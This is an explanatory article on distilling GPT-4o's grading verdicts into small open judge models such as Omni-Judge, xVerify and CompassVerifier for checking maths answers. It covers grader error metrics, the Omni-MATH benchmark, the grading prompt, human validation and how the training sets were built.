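# Training small open judge models on GPT-4o's verdicts to grade maths answers

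## The grading problem and the idea of a distilled judge

Language models answer mathematics problems in free form, with a page or more of working and a result somewhere near the end. Scoring thousands of these responses, to rank models on a benchmark or reward them during training, requires an automatic grader that compares each result with a stored correct answer. Three kinds of grader are in use. A rule-based checker applies hand-written comparison rules. A large commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, can make the comparison when prompted to. A small judge is an open model, typically with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained specifically for this task, often on verdicts from a larger model.

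Omni-Judge is a well-documented small judge with 8 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. Researchers at Peking University, Alibaba and other institutions released it in October 2024. They built it for Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which fixed rules misgraded many answers.

### What the grader has to decide

A grader takes three inputs: the problem, the reference answer (the stored answer, which the grader treats as correct) and the response of the solver (the language model being tested). It returns a verdict of TRUE if the solver's final answer matches the reference answer and FALSE otherwise. The verdict doesn't depend on the working, so a solver that reaches the reference answer through bad reasoning still gets TRUE. If the reference answer is wrong, a solver that answers correctly gets FALSE.

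The task has two steps, which Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write as one function:

$$E(q, r, a_{ref}) = \psi(\varepsilon(q, r),\ a_{ref})$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $r$ the response and $a_{ref}$ the reference answer. The function $\varepsilon$ collects the candidate answers in the response and picks the one that best fits the problem as the final answer. The function $\psi$ then returns 1 if two answers are mathematically equivalent, even if their notation differs, and 0 otherwise.

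Finding the final answer in a long response can be hard, because the response also contains intermediate results and sometimes a conclusion that the solver later withdraws. Evaluation software has mostly relied on regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "whatever follows the words *The answer is*". In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested existing evaluation frameworks on multiple-choice, short-text, classification and maths questions, and the best one extracted the answer correctly 74.38% of the time. They also scored a single model, Llama 3 8B, on the school-maths benchmark GSM8K with three frameworks, which gave it 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%.

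Equivalence between answers can be easy or hard to check. If the reference answer is 3/2 and the solver writes 1.5, the strings differ, but any program that can do arithmetic can confirm that the numbers are equal. A harder case comes from an Omni-MATH problem that asks for all positive integers $m$ for which there is a prime $p$ that does not divide $n^m - m$ for any integer $n$. The reference answer is "$m \neq 1$", and a solver answered "all integers $m \geq 2$". These conditions differ in general, since 0 and −3 satisfy only the first, but they describe the same set here because the problem restricts $m$ to positive integers. A grader needs the problem to establish this, and $\psi$ in the formula above takes only the two answers, so the formula as written does not cover this pair. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which $0.5\pi$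 and 90° are the same angle in a geometry problem, but the expression $0.5\pi$ alone does not show that it is an angle.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader can pass a wrong answer (false acceptance) or fail a correct one (false rejection). The invented counts below are for a grader that has marked 100 responses, 60 of which are correct.

| | Grader returns TRUE | Grader returns FALSE | Total |
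|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Answer is wrong | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

This grader falsely accepts 2 of the 40 wrong answers, a rate of 5%, and falsely rejects 9 of the 60 right ones, a rate of 15%. The standard measures follow from the same four cells:

- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right: 51/53, or 96%.
- Recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts: 51/60, or 85%.
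- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, here 90%. It falls when a grader misses right answers and also when it passes wrong ones.
- Agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Between this grader and the truth it is (51 + 38)/100, or 89%.

The solver earned 60%, but its published score would be 53% because the grader rejected nine correct answers and accepted two wrong ones. If the grader had made nine errors of each kind, the score would have been correct despite 18 wrong verdicts, so a plausible score is poor evidence that a grader is accurate.

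Agreement also depends on how many of the answers are right. If a solver gets only 10 of 100 problems right, a grader that always returns FALSE agrees with the truth on 90% of them but has a recall of zero. Cohen's kappa reduces this problem by correcting for chance agreement. Agreement between two graders doesn't show which of them is correct. This matters for Omni-Judge because its makers measured it mainly against GPT-4o. They call agreement "consistency" in their paper.

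### How far rules go

A rule-based checker typically takes the solver's last boxed expression, strips the formatting, and compares the result with the reference answer, first as text, then as a number within some tolerance, then symbolically with a computer algebra system. It uses almost no compute and gives the same verdict every time.

When a rule-based checker accepts an answer, the answer is nearly always right. Huang and colleagues ran three popular checkers on a strong open solver's responses to problems from four maths datasets, and each had a precision above 99%. Their recall averaged 86% and dropped to 78% on the hardest dataset. For one checker, they also compared solvers and found that recall declined as the solvers got stronger. They attribute this to complex problems that only strong solvers finish and whose answers the rules misjudge. This study too takes a large model's verdicts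 as the standard, using labels from GPT-4o after checking its judgements against those of humans.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four checkers without needing a human or a model to decide who was right. It rewrote known correct answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, so every rejection is a proven error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the library's default setting. For example, the checker accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it.

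That result means that much of the damage is easy to repair, and that comparing a language model with a sloppy checker makes the model look better than it should. Real solvers also do not produce Xin's rewrites at equal rates, so 53.8% does not predict how the weakest checker would perform on a benchmark. But tidying strings does not help with "$m \neq 1$", and a more lenient checker can accept wrong answers. One checker in the audit allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and rejected every such answer when the correct value was lower.

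Rules reject many correct responses in real data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, cites an audit of 226,000 responses that rules had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. This figure is a share of the rejections, not a false rejection rate. In the invented table, the corresponding share is 9 out of 47, or 19%, while the false rejection rate is 15%.

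### Omni-MATH

The benchmark behind Omni-Judge was built to address a shortage of hard problems. By 2024 OpenAI's o1 model was scoring 94.8% on MATH, which had until then been a demanding test. *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore collected 4,428 competition problems, sorted into more than 33 subfields and more than ten levels of difficulty. Of these, 3,242 came from the contests' own pages and 1,186 from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. About half come from a single contest, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and the contests range from introductory Canadian school competitions to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Annotators checked the answers against their sources and discarded proof problems and multi-part questions, though a later audit found 247 problems unsuited to grading against an exact answer. The best solver in the original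 tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, reached 60.54%. By January 2026 the leading models scored around 85%, according to *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026).

Hard problems tend to have awkward answers. Gao and colleagues drew 200 problems at random and sorted them by the format of the reference answer:

| Format of the answer | Problems out of 200 |
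|---|---|
| Single number | 95 |
| One formula | 51 |
| Tuple | 2 |
| Several formulas | 8 |
| Function | 9 |
| Several functions | 1 |
| Free text | 34 |

The authors count numbers, single formulas and tuples as easy to extract with rules. These make up 148 of the 200, or 74%, with a sampling error of about six points either way. Most of the rest is free text, such as "No winning strategy; the game can last indefinitely", which a solver can phrase in many ways. Even in the easy formats, a simple rule can fail if the items are in a different order. The solution to one problem is four quadruples of integers, and a solver that listed the right four in another order needed a grader that ignored order.

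The same paper offers a direct comparison. Gao and colleagues graded o1-mini's answers to all 4,428 problems twice, once with rules built on the algebra package SymPy and once with GPT-4o:

| | GPT-4o accepts | GPT-4o rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 2,053 | 66 | 2,119 |
| Rules reject | 545 | 1,764 | 2,309 |
| Total | 2,598 | 1,830 | 4,428 |

A solver's accuracy is the share of its answers that the grader accepts, so the same 4,428 answers from o1-mini score 47.9% (2,119 accepted) under the rules and 58.7% (2,598 accepted) under GPT-4o. This gap of almost 11 points is wider than the 8 points between o1-mini and the runner-up, o1-preview, in the paper's main results. Those results give o1-mini 60.54% rather than 58.7%, although GPT-4o was the grader both times. The comparison with rules used a system prompt that made o1-mini box its answers, so the two figures may come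 from different sets of responses.

GPT-4o and the rules agree on 3,817 answers, or 86.2%. In 545 of the 611 disagreements, GPT-4o accepts an answer that the rules reject. The table alone doesn't show which grader was right, and the authors treat every disagreement as a possible error by either. If GPT-4o were always right, the rules would have a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 79.0%, very close to the 78% recall that Huang and colleagues found on their hardest dataset.

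Of the 66 answers that only the rules accepted, 30 were parsing failures. The program had reduced both the solver's answer and the reference answer to empty strings and marked them as equal. The authors initially read all 66 as mistakes by GPT-4o, but only the other 36 could be, and several of those are debatable.

One remedy is to keep the rules and drop the problems they cannot handle. Gao and colleagues also did this, and ended with a subset of 2,821 problems on which rule-based grading ranks the solvers in the same order as GPT-4o does on the full set. This removed 1,607 problems, more than a third of the benchmark. The losses are concentrated in questions whose answers are functions, lists of formulas or sentences, where a better grader is also useful. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a March 2026 paper that trained solvers on rewards from both rule-based and model-based graders,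 found that a strong model-based grader is highly important when answers are harder to verify.

### Copying the large model's verdicts

Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the full benchmark. Their prompt supplies the problem, the reference answer and the solver's response, and asks for the extracted final answer, a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, and a short written justification. GPT-4o graded the "$m \neq 1$" case correctly, noting in its justification that both answers exclude only $m = 1$ from the positive integers. However, it makes errors of its own, and every verdict costs money, which adds up when each new solver means another 4,428 responses to grade.

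Omni-Judge is the attempt to get similar verdicts from a model that anyone can download. The method is distillation: training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Each training example pairs an input $x$, made up of a problem, a reference answer and a response, with the text $y$ that GPT-4o wrote about it. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the small model's parameters $\theta$ to make that text more probable, piece by piece, by lowering the loss

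$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the next piece of the teacher's text and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is small when the small model, given the same input, would have written nearly what GPT-4o wrote.

This formula doesn't include whether the solver's answer is right. If GPT-4o wrongly passes an answer, the training pushes the small judge to pass it too and to give the same bad reason. The small judge may still avoid some of GPT-4o's random errors, because they follow no pattern it could learn, but it will tend to copy the systematic ones.

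A small model may be able to grade maths answers well, because checking an answer against a reference is much easier than solving the problem, and training on one narrow task can make up for size. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a fine-tuned model with only 500 million parameters extracted final answers with 93.42% accuracy, compared with 74.38% for the best regular expressions. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuned judges as an often preferred alternative to prompting the largest models, since they perform better at smaller sizes. But the training has to fit the task. Chen and colleagues point out that most earlier judge models were trained to score qualities such as helpfulness, and that using a cut-off to turn such a score into right or wrong is unreliable.

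Omni-Judge starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and returns the same three items that GPT-4o's prompt requests. Its model card includes an example in which the solver must find the smallest positive integer $n$ that makes $\sqrt{100+\sqrt{n}}+\sqrt{100-\sqrt{n}}$ an integer. The reference answer is 6156. The solver's response takes 13 numbered steps and concludes with 9216, which does make the sum an integer (14 + 2 = 16) but is not the smallest number that does. Omni-Judge extracted 9216 and returned FALSE on the grounds that it does not match 6156, so it did not have to find the flaw in the algebra.

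## Getting verdicts from GPT-4o and checking them

Omni-Judge learned to grade from GPT-4o's verdicts, so its quality depends on the instructions GPT-4o received and how often its verdicts were correct. Gao and colleagues published their grading prompt, and four students checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 responses.

### The grading prompt

Gao and colleagues wrote the prompt in the first person, as a mathematics teacher who wants help marking a student's answer to a problem against a reference answer. The "student" is the solver. GPT-4o has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, regardless of wording or format.

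The prompt gives GPT-4o two tasks. The first is to check whether the two answers are mathematically or notationally equivalent, with special attention to LaTeX, the markup language solvers usually use for formulas. GPT-4o should confirm that the relationships, variables and operations in both answers are equivalent. The second is to explain the verdict briefly, in a professional tone, to an audience of students. Omni-Judge learned this style along with the verdicts. In the example on its model card, its justification begins with "The student's answer of 9216".

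GPT-4o returns a report with three parts, each under a fixed heading. The first is the final answer, copied from the LaTeX box that solvers conventionally put around it, the second is the verdict, TRUE or FALSE, and the third is the justification. The headings let a program find the verdict without interpreting any prose. The report ends with a closing line, and its absence is a sign that the output broke off early. Because a language model writes from left to right, the justification cannot change the verdict that comes before it.

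The prompt also includes worked examples, and the paper prints the finished reports for three of them:

- The problem asks how many four-digit numbers begin with 1 and have exactly two identical digits. The reference answer is 432 and the student's is 216. The justification points out that the student counted only the numbers in which the repeated digit is 1. There are 216 of these, and another 216 in which a different digit repeats.
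- The student claims that one player has a winning strategy in a game that can go on forever.
- The student never reaches a final answer, so the report gives the answer as "None".

Some responses may have been unfinished, because Gao and colleagues limited most solvers to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) and the two o1 models to 4,096.

All three reports end in FALSE. Examples with the same verdict can bias a model towards it, so a mixture would have been safer. Any such bias was not overwhelming, since GPT-4o still accepted 2,598 of o1-mini's 4,428 answers, but it could explain some false rejections.

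### What the rules buy and cost

The prompt ends with a short list of rules, the first of which is that the reference answer is always correct. GPT-4o needs this rule because it can't reliably solve the problems itself. It got only 30.49% of Omni-MATH right, and 15.81% of the hardest of four difficulty tiers. If it graded against its own answers, it would fail many correct responses.

This rule causes grading errors when the reference answer is wrong. Of the problems in Omni-MATH, 888 came from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where users post their own solutions. After two rounds of filtering, Gao and colleagues spot-checked 150 forum answers and found 146 correct. At that rate, about 24 of the 888 problems would have a wrong reference answer, and GPT-4o should mark every correct response to them as wrong. Ballon and colleagues note that wrong reference answers persist even in widely used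 benchmarks.

Another rule makes the verdict FALSE if the answer is almost correct but has a minor mistake, so finding three of an equation's four solutions earns no partial credit. GPT-4o still has to judge what counts as a mistake. For example, the printed rules don't cover answers that leave out a unit or a condition the problem already implies.

Other researchers have settled such cases differently. Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, used GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, to grade answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Their prompt is much shorter and more lenient:

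| | Omni-MATH prompt | MATH-500 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| Input | Problem, reference answer, full response | Two answers, without the problem |
| Numerical differences | No stated tolerance | Accepts a "reasonable" tolerance |
| Missing units | No stated rule | Benefit of the doubt, so "72 degrees" matches "72" |
| Examples | Three printed, all FALSE | Eight, only one of them a mismatch |
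| Output | Extracted answer, verdict, justification | "Yes" or "No" |

The MATH-500 prompt costs less to run, because the grader reads two short expressions and writes one word. But it leaves out the problem, which the grader needs to recognise that "$m \neq 1$" and "$m \geq 2$" are equivalent. The two prompts also apply different standards for a correct answer. A small judge trained on verdicts from either prompt would learn that prompt's standard, and editing the teacher's instructions afterwards would not alone change it.

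The last substantive rule is that only the boxed answer counts. This means GPT-4o does not have to assess pages of working, which it might get wrong, and the verdict does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. But the rule assumes that the solver boxes its answer. For chat models with no recommended maths prompt, Gao and colleagues sent the problem with only the instruction that the model was an experienced mathematics educator, which does not ask for a box. The solver that answered "all integers $m \geq 2$" put its conclusion in bold instead, and GPT-4o still accepted it.

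So GPT-4o applies the rule loosely. This allows correct answers to be accepted from solvers that format them differently, but when an unboxed response contains several candidate answers, GPT-4o has no guidance on which one to grade. The worked examples don't follow the rule strictly either, since the justification for the 216 example discusses an error in the student's working.

### Checking 100 verdicts by hand

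To find out how reliable GPT-4o's verdicts were, Gao and colleagues selected 100 responses, each to a different problem, covering all levels of difficulty. The responses came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Qwen2.5-MATH-72b-Instruct and GPT-4o itself. Two PhD students and two master's students each marked 50 responses, so every response received two human verdicts. They were told to rely mostly on the reference answer rather than on their own judgement of the problem.

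The two human verdicts differed on three of the 100 responses, and the annotators settled these by discussion. GPT-4o matched the final human verdict on 98 responses and Omni-Judge on 86.

With 98 matches out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's accuracy is about 93% to 99%, using Wilson's method, which is more reliable near 100% than the usual formula. If GPT-4o is equally accurate on the whole benchmark, it makes between 25 and 310 wrong verdicts each time it grades a solver on all 4,428 problems.

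GPT-4o agreed with the annotators much more often than a grader that always returned FALSE would have. The three solvers averaged 31% on Omni-MATH, so if the sample has the same mix of right and wrong answers, such a grader would match the annotators on about 69 answers. Under that assumption, GPT-4o's 98 matches correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The figure of 98 may be slightly too high, though. Gao and colleagues attribute the discrepancies mainly to GPT-4o mistaking the student's answer for the reference answer. They blame the prompt's formatting and say they solved the problem by changing the layout of the worked examples. They do not say whether they counted the 98 matches before or after this change. If they counted them afterwards, they tested the prompt on the same responses they had used to improve it.

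A sample of 100 is also too small to show whether GPT-4o is more prone to rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. Suppose 31 of the answers were right. If both mismatches were rejections of right answers, the false rejection rate would be 2 in 31, or about 6%. If both were acceptances of wrong answers, the false rejection rate would be zero and the false acceptance rate 2 in 69, or about 3%. The two kinds of error would affect a benchmark score differently, and the authors do not report which occurred.

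The same difficulty applies to types of answer. About 17% of Omni-MATH's reference answers are free text, so the sample probably contains around 17 of them. Even if GPT-4o graded all 17 correctly, its error rate on free text could be substantial, because a grader that is wrong 16% of the time would grade 17 such answers correctly about once in 20 attempts. A larger sample of these answers would have justified the extra annotation.

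The sample also leaves out the strongest solvers. The three that supplied the responses scored between 26% and 36% on the benchmark, compared with 60.54% for o1-mini. A stronger solver gets more of the hard problems right, and it may express those answers in forms that weaker solvers rarely produce. Judges can also be less accurate on harder material. On university-level problems, the F1 of the best language-model judge has been as low as 80%, well below what the 98 matches would suggest for competition problems. Finally, GPT-4o was one of the three solvers, so it graded some of its own responses, and there is no separate figure for those.

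### Errors on o1-mini's answers

The comparison between GPT-4o and the rule-based checker covers answers to all 4,428 problems from o1-mini, a strong solver. But it is a less direct check because no person decided which grader was right. Apart from the rule-based checker's 30 parsing failures, GPT-4o rejected 36 answers that the checker accepted, and these are the most suspicious cases.

In one case that Gao and colleagues call contentious, GPT-4o rejected an answer for omitting a condition. An annotator might well have accepted it, but GPT-4o had instructions to return FALSE for minor mistakes, so the rejection may come from the prompt rather than a misreading of the mathematics.

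Excluding the parsing failures, the rules accepted 2,089 answers, and GPT-4o rejected 36 of them, or 1.7%. Answers that the rules accept are nearly always correct, so GPT-4o's false rejection rate is probably no higher than about 2% for answers simple enough for rules to recognise.

The comparison can miss two other kinds of error. GPT-4o accepted 545 answers that the rules rejected, and any wrong answers among them would be false acceptances. Gao and colleagues did not separate the wrong answers from the correct ones. They classed the problems as unsuitable for rule-based grading and set them aside. Both graders also rejected 1,764 answers, and the comparison cannot show whether any of these were correct. A 2% error rate over the whole benchmark would mean about 89 wrong verdicts. At most 36 of them could be among the suspicious cases, so the comparison would miss the other 53 or more.

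The authors also graded seven solvers by rules on the 2,821 problems they had kept for that purpose, and compared the scores with those GPT-4o gave on all 4,428. No solver's two scores differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the authors had already removed every problem on which the two graders disagreed about o1-mini. The two scores also cover different sets of problems, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

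Together with the human check, these results indicate that GPT-4o is a good teacher for ordinary numerical and symbolic answers. They provide much less evidence about how well it grades free-text answers or how often it accepts wrong ones.

### Repeating the labelling in late 2026

There is little time left to get more verdicts from the version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues used. They call their grader only "GPT-4o", a name that covers several dated versions. Their paper first appeared in October 2024, so they probably used the version from May or August of that year.

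The May version was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. OpenAI will shut down the August version, and a later one from November 2024, on 14 January 2027. As of early December 2026, developers can call the August version for about six more weeks. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

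OpenAI also retired the original solvers o1-preview, in July 2025, and o1-mini, in October 2025. Researchers can't generate new responses from them, so regrading their answers requires stored copies.

The recommended replacement for GPT-4o is gpt-6-luna, a much newer model. It may well be a better grader, but the 98 matches out of 100 were GPT-4o's, and the newer model could grade answers with omitted conditions or missing units differently. If it does, mixing the two models' verdicts in one training set would train a small judge on inconsistent verdicts for the same kind of answer.

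A sensible way to switch is to grade a set of stored responses with both models while both are available, and have people settle the disagreements. If the models agree about 98% of the time, 1,000 responses are enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. The disagreements, perhaps 20, would show which model is stricter and on what. After 14 January, this comparison will be possible only for responses that GPT-4o has already graded, so its full reports are worth saving, not just its verdicts.

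Omni-Judge does not depend on any of this once someone has downloaded it. A researcher can keep the weights and get comparable scores from them years later. Small open judges have this practical advantage regardless of their accuracy.

### What OpenAI's terms allow

A developer with access to GPT-4o may still not be allowed to train on its verdicts. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), which predate Omni-MATH, prohibit customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. They make an exception for models mainly intended to "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided the developer does not distribute these models or make them commercially available to third parties.

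A judge that labels answers TRUE or FALSE is arguably a classifier, even though it also writes a justification. A laboratory that trained one on GPT-4o's verdicts and used it only internally would have had a good case for the exception. Omni-Judge doesn't meet the exception's condition, because its makers published the weights. Its download page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and redistribute the model, including commercially.

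That does not establish a breach, because the underlying ban applies only to models that compete with OpenAI, and whether Omni-Judge does can be read either way. An 8-billion-parameter maths grader can't substitute for a general assistant, but Omni-Judge is meant to replace paid calls to GPT-4o, and OpenAI itself offered graders on Evals, its platform for testing models, which it scheduled to close on 30 November 2026.

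OpenAI's later services agreement, from May 2025, leaves the same uncertainty. The customer owns all output but may not use it to develop competing models, "except for a Permitted Exception". A customer who owns a set of verdicts is therefore not free to train just any model on them.

Someone building a new judge could cautiously keep the model in-house if the current exception covers it, get written permission from OpenAI, or choose a teacher whose licence permits training on its outputs. An openly licensed teacher with downloadable weights would also remove the risk of a shutdown. People would need to check that teacher's verdicts separately, preferably on more than 100 responses and with extra free-text answers.

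## Building the training set

To train a small judge, a team needs thousands of graded responses, each stored with its problem and reference answer. The teacher model supplies most of the grades, but the team has to decide which responses to grade, which to discard, and whether to add artificial ones. The methods for doing this became more elaborate from Omni-Judge to xVerify to CompassVerifier.

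### Omni-Judge: five solvers on one benchmark

Gao and colleagues turned their GPT-4o evaluations on Omni-MATH into 17,618 examples for training, about 2,200 for validation (checking progress during training) and about 2,200 for the final test, all with labels from GPT-4o.

The responses came from five solvers: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Qwen2.5-MATH-7b-Instruct, o1-preview and o1-mini. The authors do not spell out how they put the set together, but its size suggests that they used five responses to each of about four-fifths of the 4,428 problems. That would be 3,542 problems and 17,710 examples, 92 more than the actual 17,618. The test set fits the same pattern, since the *Omni-Judge* model card gives its exact size as 2,220, or five responses to each of 444 problems, about a tenth of the benchmark.

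If this inference is right, Omni-Judge was trained on about 80% of Omni-MATH's problems and reference answers. This does not inflate its published agreement with GPT-4o, which was measured on problems outside its training set. But if someone uses it to grade a new solver on the full benchmark, most of the problems will be ones it was trained on, and it may grade those more accurately than equally difficult problems from another benchmark.

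### Why the split is by question

Gao and colleagues put each problem in only one of the three sets. Shuffling the responses would have been easier, but it would have left almost no new problems to test on. If each response had an 80% chance of landing in the training set, the chance that all four other responses to a test problem stayed out of training would be $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, so the judge would have seen the problem in training for 99.8% of its test responses.

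This matters because different solvers can make the same mistake. In one worked example in the grading prompt, the reference answer is 432 and the student answers 216. If several solvers answered 216, a judge that had seen it marked FALSE could repeat the verdict without comparing the two answers. It could also remember that "$m \geq 2$" is acceptable for one problem without learning why. A test on the same problems would count both as successes and overstate how well the judge handles new problems.

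The same contest problem can appear in several collections with small changes, so separating questions within one dataset is not always enough. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a system that builds grading rules instead of training a model, uses a stricter procedure. It removes examples from the data used to build its rules if their questions or reference answers exactly or approximately match those in its evaluation benchmarks.

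### xVerify: two rounds of GPT-4o and some human checking

xVerify is a family of small judges that grade maths, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. Chen and colleagues built its dataset, VAR (Verify Answer for Reasoning), from the responses of 19 solvers on 24 datasets. They prompted the solvers in eight ways, varying whether the prompt included five worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or required a closing sentence of the form "The answer is". This gave them 191,600 responses.

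They selected about a quarter of these, with 36,941 for training, 5,194 for testing and 5,366 for a separate "generalisation set". The training and test items come from 15 solvers and 17 datasets. The generalisation set uses the seven other datasets and adds four solvers absent from the training data, so it is a harder test than one with only new questions.

GPT-4o graded every selected response twice, with a different prompt each time. Both prompts put the reasoning before the verdict, whereas the Omni-MATH prompt puts the verdict first. Eight annotators then graded the more challenging maths items in the training set, any training item on which GPT-4o's two verdicts differed, and every item in the other two sets. Their written rules covered cases that the Omni-MATH prompt leaves open. For example, a response that keeps changing its answer without settling on one is wrong, but if a response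 states a clear answer and then breaks off during a final check, the stated answer counts.

The last step was data augmentation, or making new examples by altering existing ones. For maths problems, GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of the reference answer and rewrote the final answers in solvers' responses. Chen and colleagues altered the options in multiple-choice questions and reworded the sentences that state the final answer.

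Augmentation increased the training set from 36,941 to 43,204 items. Altered multiple-choice items seem to account for nearly all of the growth, since the final set contains 6,264 of them and the total rose by 6,263. The rewritten maths answers may have replaced original items instead of adding to them.

Maths makes up 15,838 of the final items, or 37%, but many of them share the same questions. Two American contests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, contribute 2,958 items from 46 training questions, an average of 64 per question, so training a judge on VAR repeats the same few reference answers many times. The MATH benchmark, by contrast, contributes 2,485 items from a pool of 2,000 questions.

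### CompassVerifier: discarding what small models can grade

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, started with 1,325,293 responses from 53 solvers to questions in maths, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Most responses are easy to grade, so they used a series of graders to find the difficult ones:

1. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, grade each response without writing out any reasoning. On some maths datasets the rule-based checker Math-Verify also votes. The authors discard every response on which all the graders agree.
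2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, grades the remaining responses under several prompts, this time with reasoning. Responses that get the same verdict each time go into the training pool.
3. For some datasets, DeepSeek-V3 grades the disputed responses again with a prompt written for that dataset.
4. The authors remove duplicates and unsuitable problems, and people grade the roughly 5,000 responses that are still in dispute. Most of the valuable cases go into the test set.

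This produced 54,420 training examples, about 4% of the original collection. Each example has the label "correct", "incorrect" or "invalid". The "invalid" label covers defective questions, refusals to answer, and responses that break off or repeat endlessly.

Comparing verdicts from several prompts also removes some borderline answers. One published prompt allows a 1% numerical tolerance, while two others test whether the values match when rounded appropriately. An answer that is off by 0.8% could pass under one prompt and fail under another, which would keep it out of the training pool. The different standards give the same verdict on most of the remaining examples, so a judge trained on them learns little about how much numerical error to allow.

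Liu and colleagues then added two kinds of artificial examples. For 18,118 of them, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers as equivalent formulas. A computer algebra system checked every rewrite, and experts reviewed some. The other 24,294 were based on known grading errors. Experts examined 5,000 graded examples and recorded why the graders had failed, and Liu and colleagues grouped these reasons into more than 20 types. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote 34 templates for such errors and generated new examples from them.

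| | Omni-Judge | xVerify | CompassVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses at the start | About 22,000 | 191,600 | 1,325,293 |
| Solvers | 5 | 15 in training, 19 in all | 53 |
| Source of training labels | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o, two prompts, with people checking some | Mostly DeepSeek-V3, several prompts |
| Easy items | Kept | Kept | Discarded |
| Artificial items | None | Equivalent answers, altered options, reworded endings | Equivalent formulas, examples of known errors |
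| Final training set | 17,618 | 43,204 | 96,832 |

### Which solvers to sample

A judge learns from the answers written by the solvers chosen for its training set. Weak solvers supply wrong and unfinished answers, and strong ones supply correct answers to hard problems, sometimes in unusual forms. Gao and colleagues included both kinds, using five solvers whose accuracy on Omni-MATH ranged from 24% to 61%.

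Answers from five solvers still cover only a limited range of writing styles. Chen and colleagues used three times as many solvers in training, with a similar number of items from each, and their eight prompts added more variety. However, one of their solvers was GPT-4o, which supplied 2,691 training items and then graded its own answers. If GPT-4o is more lenient towards its own way of writing, xVerify could learn the same preference, and human checks would correct only some of these labels. None of the answers in Omni-Judge's training data came from GPT-4o.

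### Balancing right and wrong answers

The five solvers whose solutions were used to train Omni-Judge averaged 39% on Omni-MATH. If the training problems are typical of the benchmark, about 6,900 of the labels are TRUE and 10,700 are FALSE. This balance is reasonable overall but varies with difficulty. The same solvers averaged 71% on the easiest of the four tiers and 26% on the hardest. A problem's difficulty is therefore a clue to the verdict, and so is the solver's style. A judge can lower its training loss by relying on these clues when the answers are hard to compare.

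The overall balance also affects how a judge treats unclear answers. Let $\pi$ be the share of correct answers in training and $p$ the probability that the judge gives to a particular answer being correct. If the share of correct answers changes to $\pi'$ but right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before, the probability should change to $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

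For example, a judge trained on data with 39% correct answers might give an answer a 40% chance of being correct. If the solver is right 85% of the time, the formula raises this to 86%, so the judge would return FALSE when TRUE is much more likely. The balance of the training data makes little difference in clear cases, where $p$ is already close to 0 or 1.

A team could make it harder for the judge to guess verdicts from a problem's difficulty or a solver's style by sampling similar numbers of right and wrong answers from each solver at each level of difficulty. *JudgeRLVR* (2026), which trains a model to judge solutions before training it to write them, prioritises problems that a solver gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. Right and wrong answers to the same problem then come from the same solver, so the judge can't rely on either cue. The wrong answers also tend to be nearly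 correct, so they are better training examples.

### Easy items and disputed items

Leaving out easy items saves computation, because a judge learns little from an example it already grades correctly with confidence. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, found that existing judges did well on responses identical to the reference answer but could fail on complicated equivalent forms. Multiple-choice and classification questions, which are among the easier items, make up 44% of xVerify's training set.

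CompassVerifier's filter discards a response as easy when its three voting models agree, even if they are all wrong. The three models belong to the same family and may make the same mistakes. CompassVerifier is itself built on Qwen2.5 models, so the examples discarded this way may be the ones that would have corrected its own errors.

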